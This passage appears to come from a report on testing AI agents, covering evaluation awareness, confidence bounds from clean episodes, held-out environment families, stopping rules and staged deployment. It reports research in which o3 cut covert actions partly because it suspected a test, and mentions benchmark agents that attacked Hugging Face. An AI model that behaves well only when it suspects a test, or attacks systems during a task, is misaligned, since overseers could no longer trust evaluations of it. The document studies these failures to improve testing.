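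Some behaviour survives such changes. That of Llama 3.3 and o1-mini, for example, persisted when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold their public goods game as a story. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with rewards for moral behaviour, such as not defecting against a cooperator. Some of the strategies it learned carried over to other two-player games. Those games also had two moves and a payoff table, so the change was small, but a staged series begins with small changes of this kind.

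### Models that notice the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it than in ordinary use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real case 83 percent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both the model and the humans did better on transcripts of agents using tools than on ordinary chats, so giving agents tools may not make a test convincing.

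Recognising a test can change how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to apply written rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. In 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent, one of the clearer cases of good behaviour carrying over to new situations. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

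Test awareness doesn't always lead to good behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for instance, knew they were working on a benchmark. Testers therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that models always behave a bit worse in real use than in tests. They can compare a model's behaviour when it mentions being tested with its behaviour when it doesn't, though it may notice a test without mentioning it.

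### What 300 clean episodes show

Suppose an agent completes 300 test episodes without a single failure. If it fails with probability p in each episode, independently of the others, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5 percent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If 300 episodes produce no failures, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent, because a higher rate would produce no failures less than 5 percent of the time. The limit after n episodes without a failure is about 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 such episodes. A single failure in 300 episodes raises the limit from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

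Even a correct limit may not be reassuring, because an agent that fails 1 percent of the time would fail about 10,000 times in a million transactions. The calculation also assumes that the episodes are independent. If the 300 episodes come from 30 trained agents that played ten each, and each agent either always fails or never does, there are only 30 independent observations and the limit rises to about 9.5 percent.

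More importantly, the limit holds only for situations sampled in the same way as those in the test. Suppose an agent fails half the time when its partner has broken a promise, and never otherwise. If broken promises occur in 0.2 percent of test episodes, the agent's failure rate in the test is 0.1 percent, and it has a 74 percent chance of completing 300 episodes without a failure. If partners break promises in 20 percent of real interactions, its failure rate there is 10 percent, which is ten times the 1 percent limit, even though that limit was correct for the test.

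To test whether results carry over, the number of environments matters more than the number of episodes. If an agent does well in all of ten environment families, the same formula gives 1 − 0.05^(1/10), so it could still fail in up to 26 percent of families. Running more episodes in the same ten families does not lower that figure. Getting it below 5 percent requires the agent to do well in all of 59 families. These figures assume that the families are a random sample of those the agent will face, but in practice designers choose the ones they can build.

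### What a credible series needs

Simple first stages make causes easier to find, but a series of stages is convincing only if it could have given a bad result. Testers should write down a prediction before each stage. For an agent meant to manage fishing quotas, they might predict that if the number of boats doubles, its catch will stay within the sustainable limit in at least 95 percent of months, and that removing communication will lower this figure by no more than 10 percentage points. They should also write down what they would expect to see if a rival explanation were true. If the agent merely copies the majority, its catch should rise when most boats overfish. A wrong prediction is useful because it shows testers that they have misunderstood the agent before anyone relies on it.

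Evaluators should withhold some environment families from developers until the final test. Testing on new scenarios from a familiar family, as in the Concordia contest, is a weaker check of whether results carry over. A held-out family loses its value once developers adjust the agent in response to its results, so a long series of tests needs several held-out families.

The team also has to set the rule for stopping before it sees the results. Suppose it needs 300 clean episodes and its agent has a true failure rate of 1 percent per episode. The agent has about a 5 percent chance of passing. If the team makes a minor, ineffective change after each failed attempt and tries again, the chance of passing at least once within ten attempts is about 40 percent. The rule would specify how many attempts the team may make, which failures end the series at once, and what the team must find out before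 it resumes.

The last stage is limited real use, because no test reproduces the mix of situations that arises in real use. The agent might first recommend quotas for a person to approve, then set them for a few boats with a hard cap on the catch, and only later set them for a whole fleet. The testers would keep recording the same measure as in the earlier stages, along with losses to people outside the group, and compare both with their predictions. A few hundred uneventful decisions would provide little evidence about rare disasters, so protection against those has to come from the caps and the ability to undo decisions.

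*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report on agents that interact across organisations, sorts deployments into three levels by who governs the agents: a single organisation, several organisations under agreed rules, or nobody in particular, as on the open internet. The levels are not a sequence of tests that an agent should pass. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues wrote the report at the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and the Australian government published it in August 2026. The report makes no policy recommendations and does not commit the government to any course of action.

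The Gradient Institute's earlier report for the department, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), recommends staged testing, moving from simulation towards deployment in steps that gradually increase exposure to possible harm. The 2026 levels are still useful for planning the last of those steps. Reid and colleagues argue that each level brings new kinds of failure and leaves the deploying organisation with less control. A company that has tested its agents only on its own systems, where it can stop all of them, should therefore treat a shared marketplace as a new environment and make new predictions for it.
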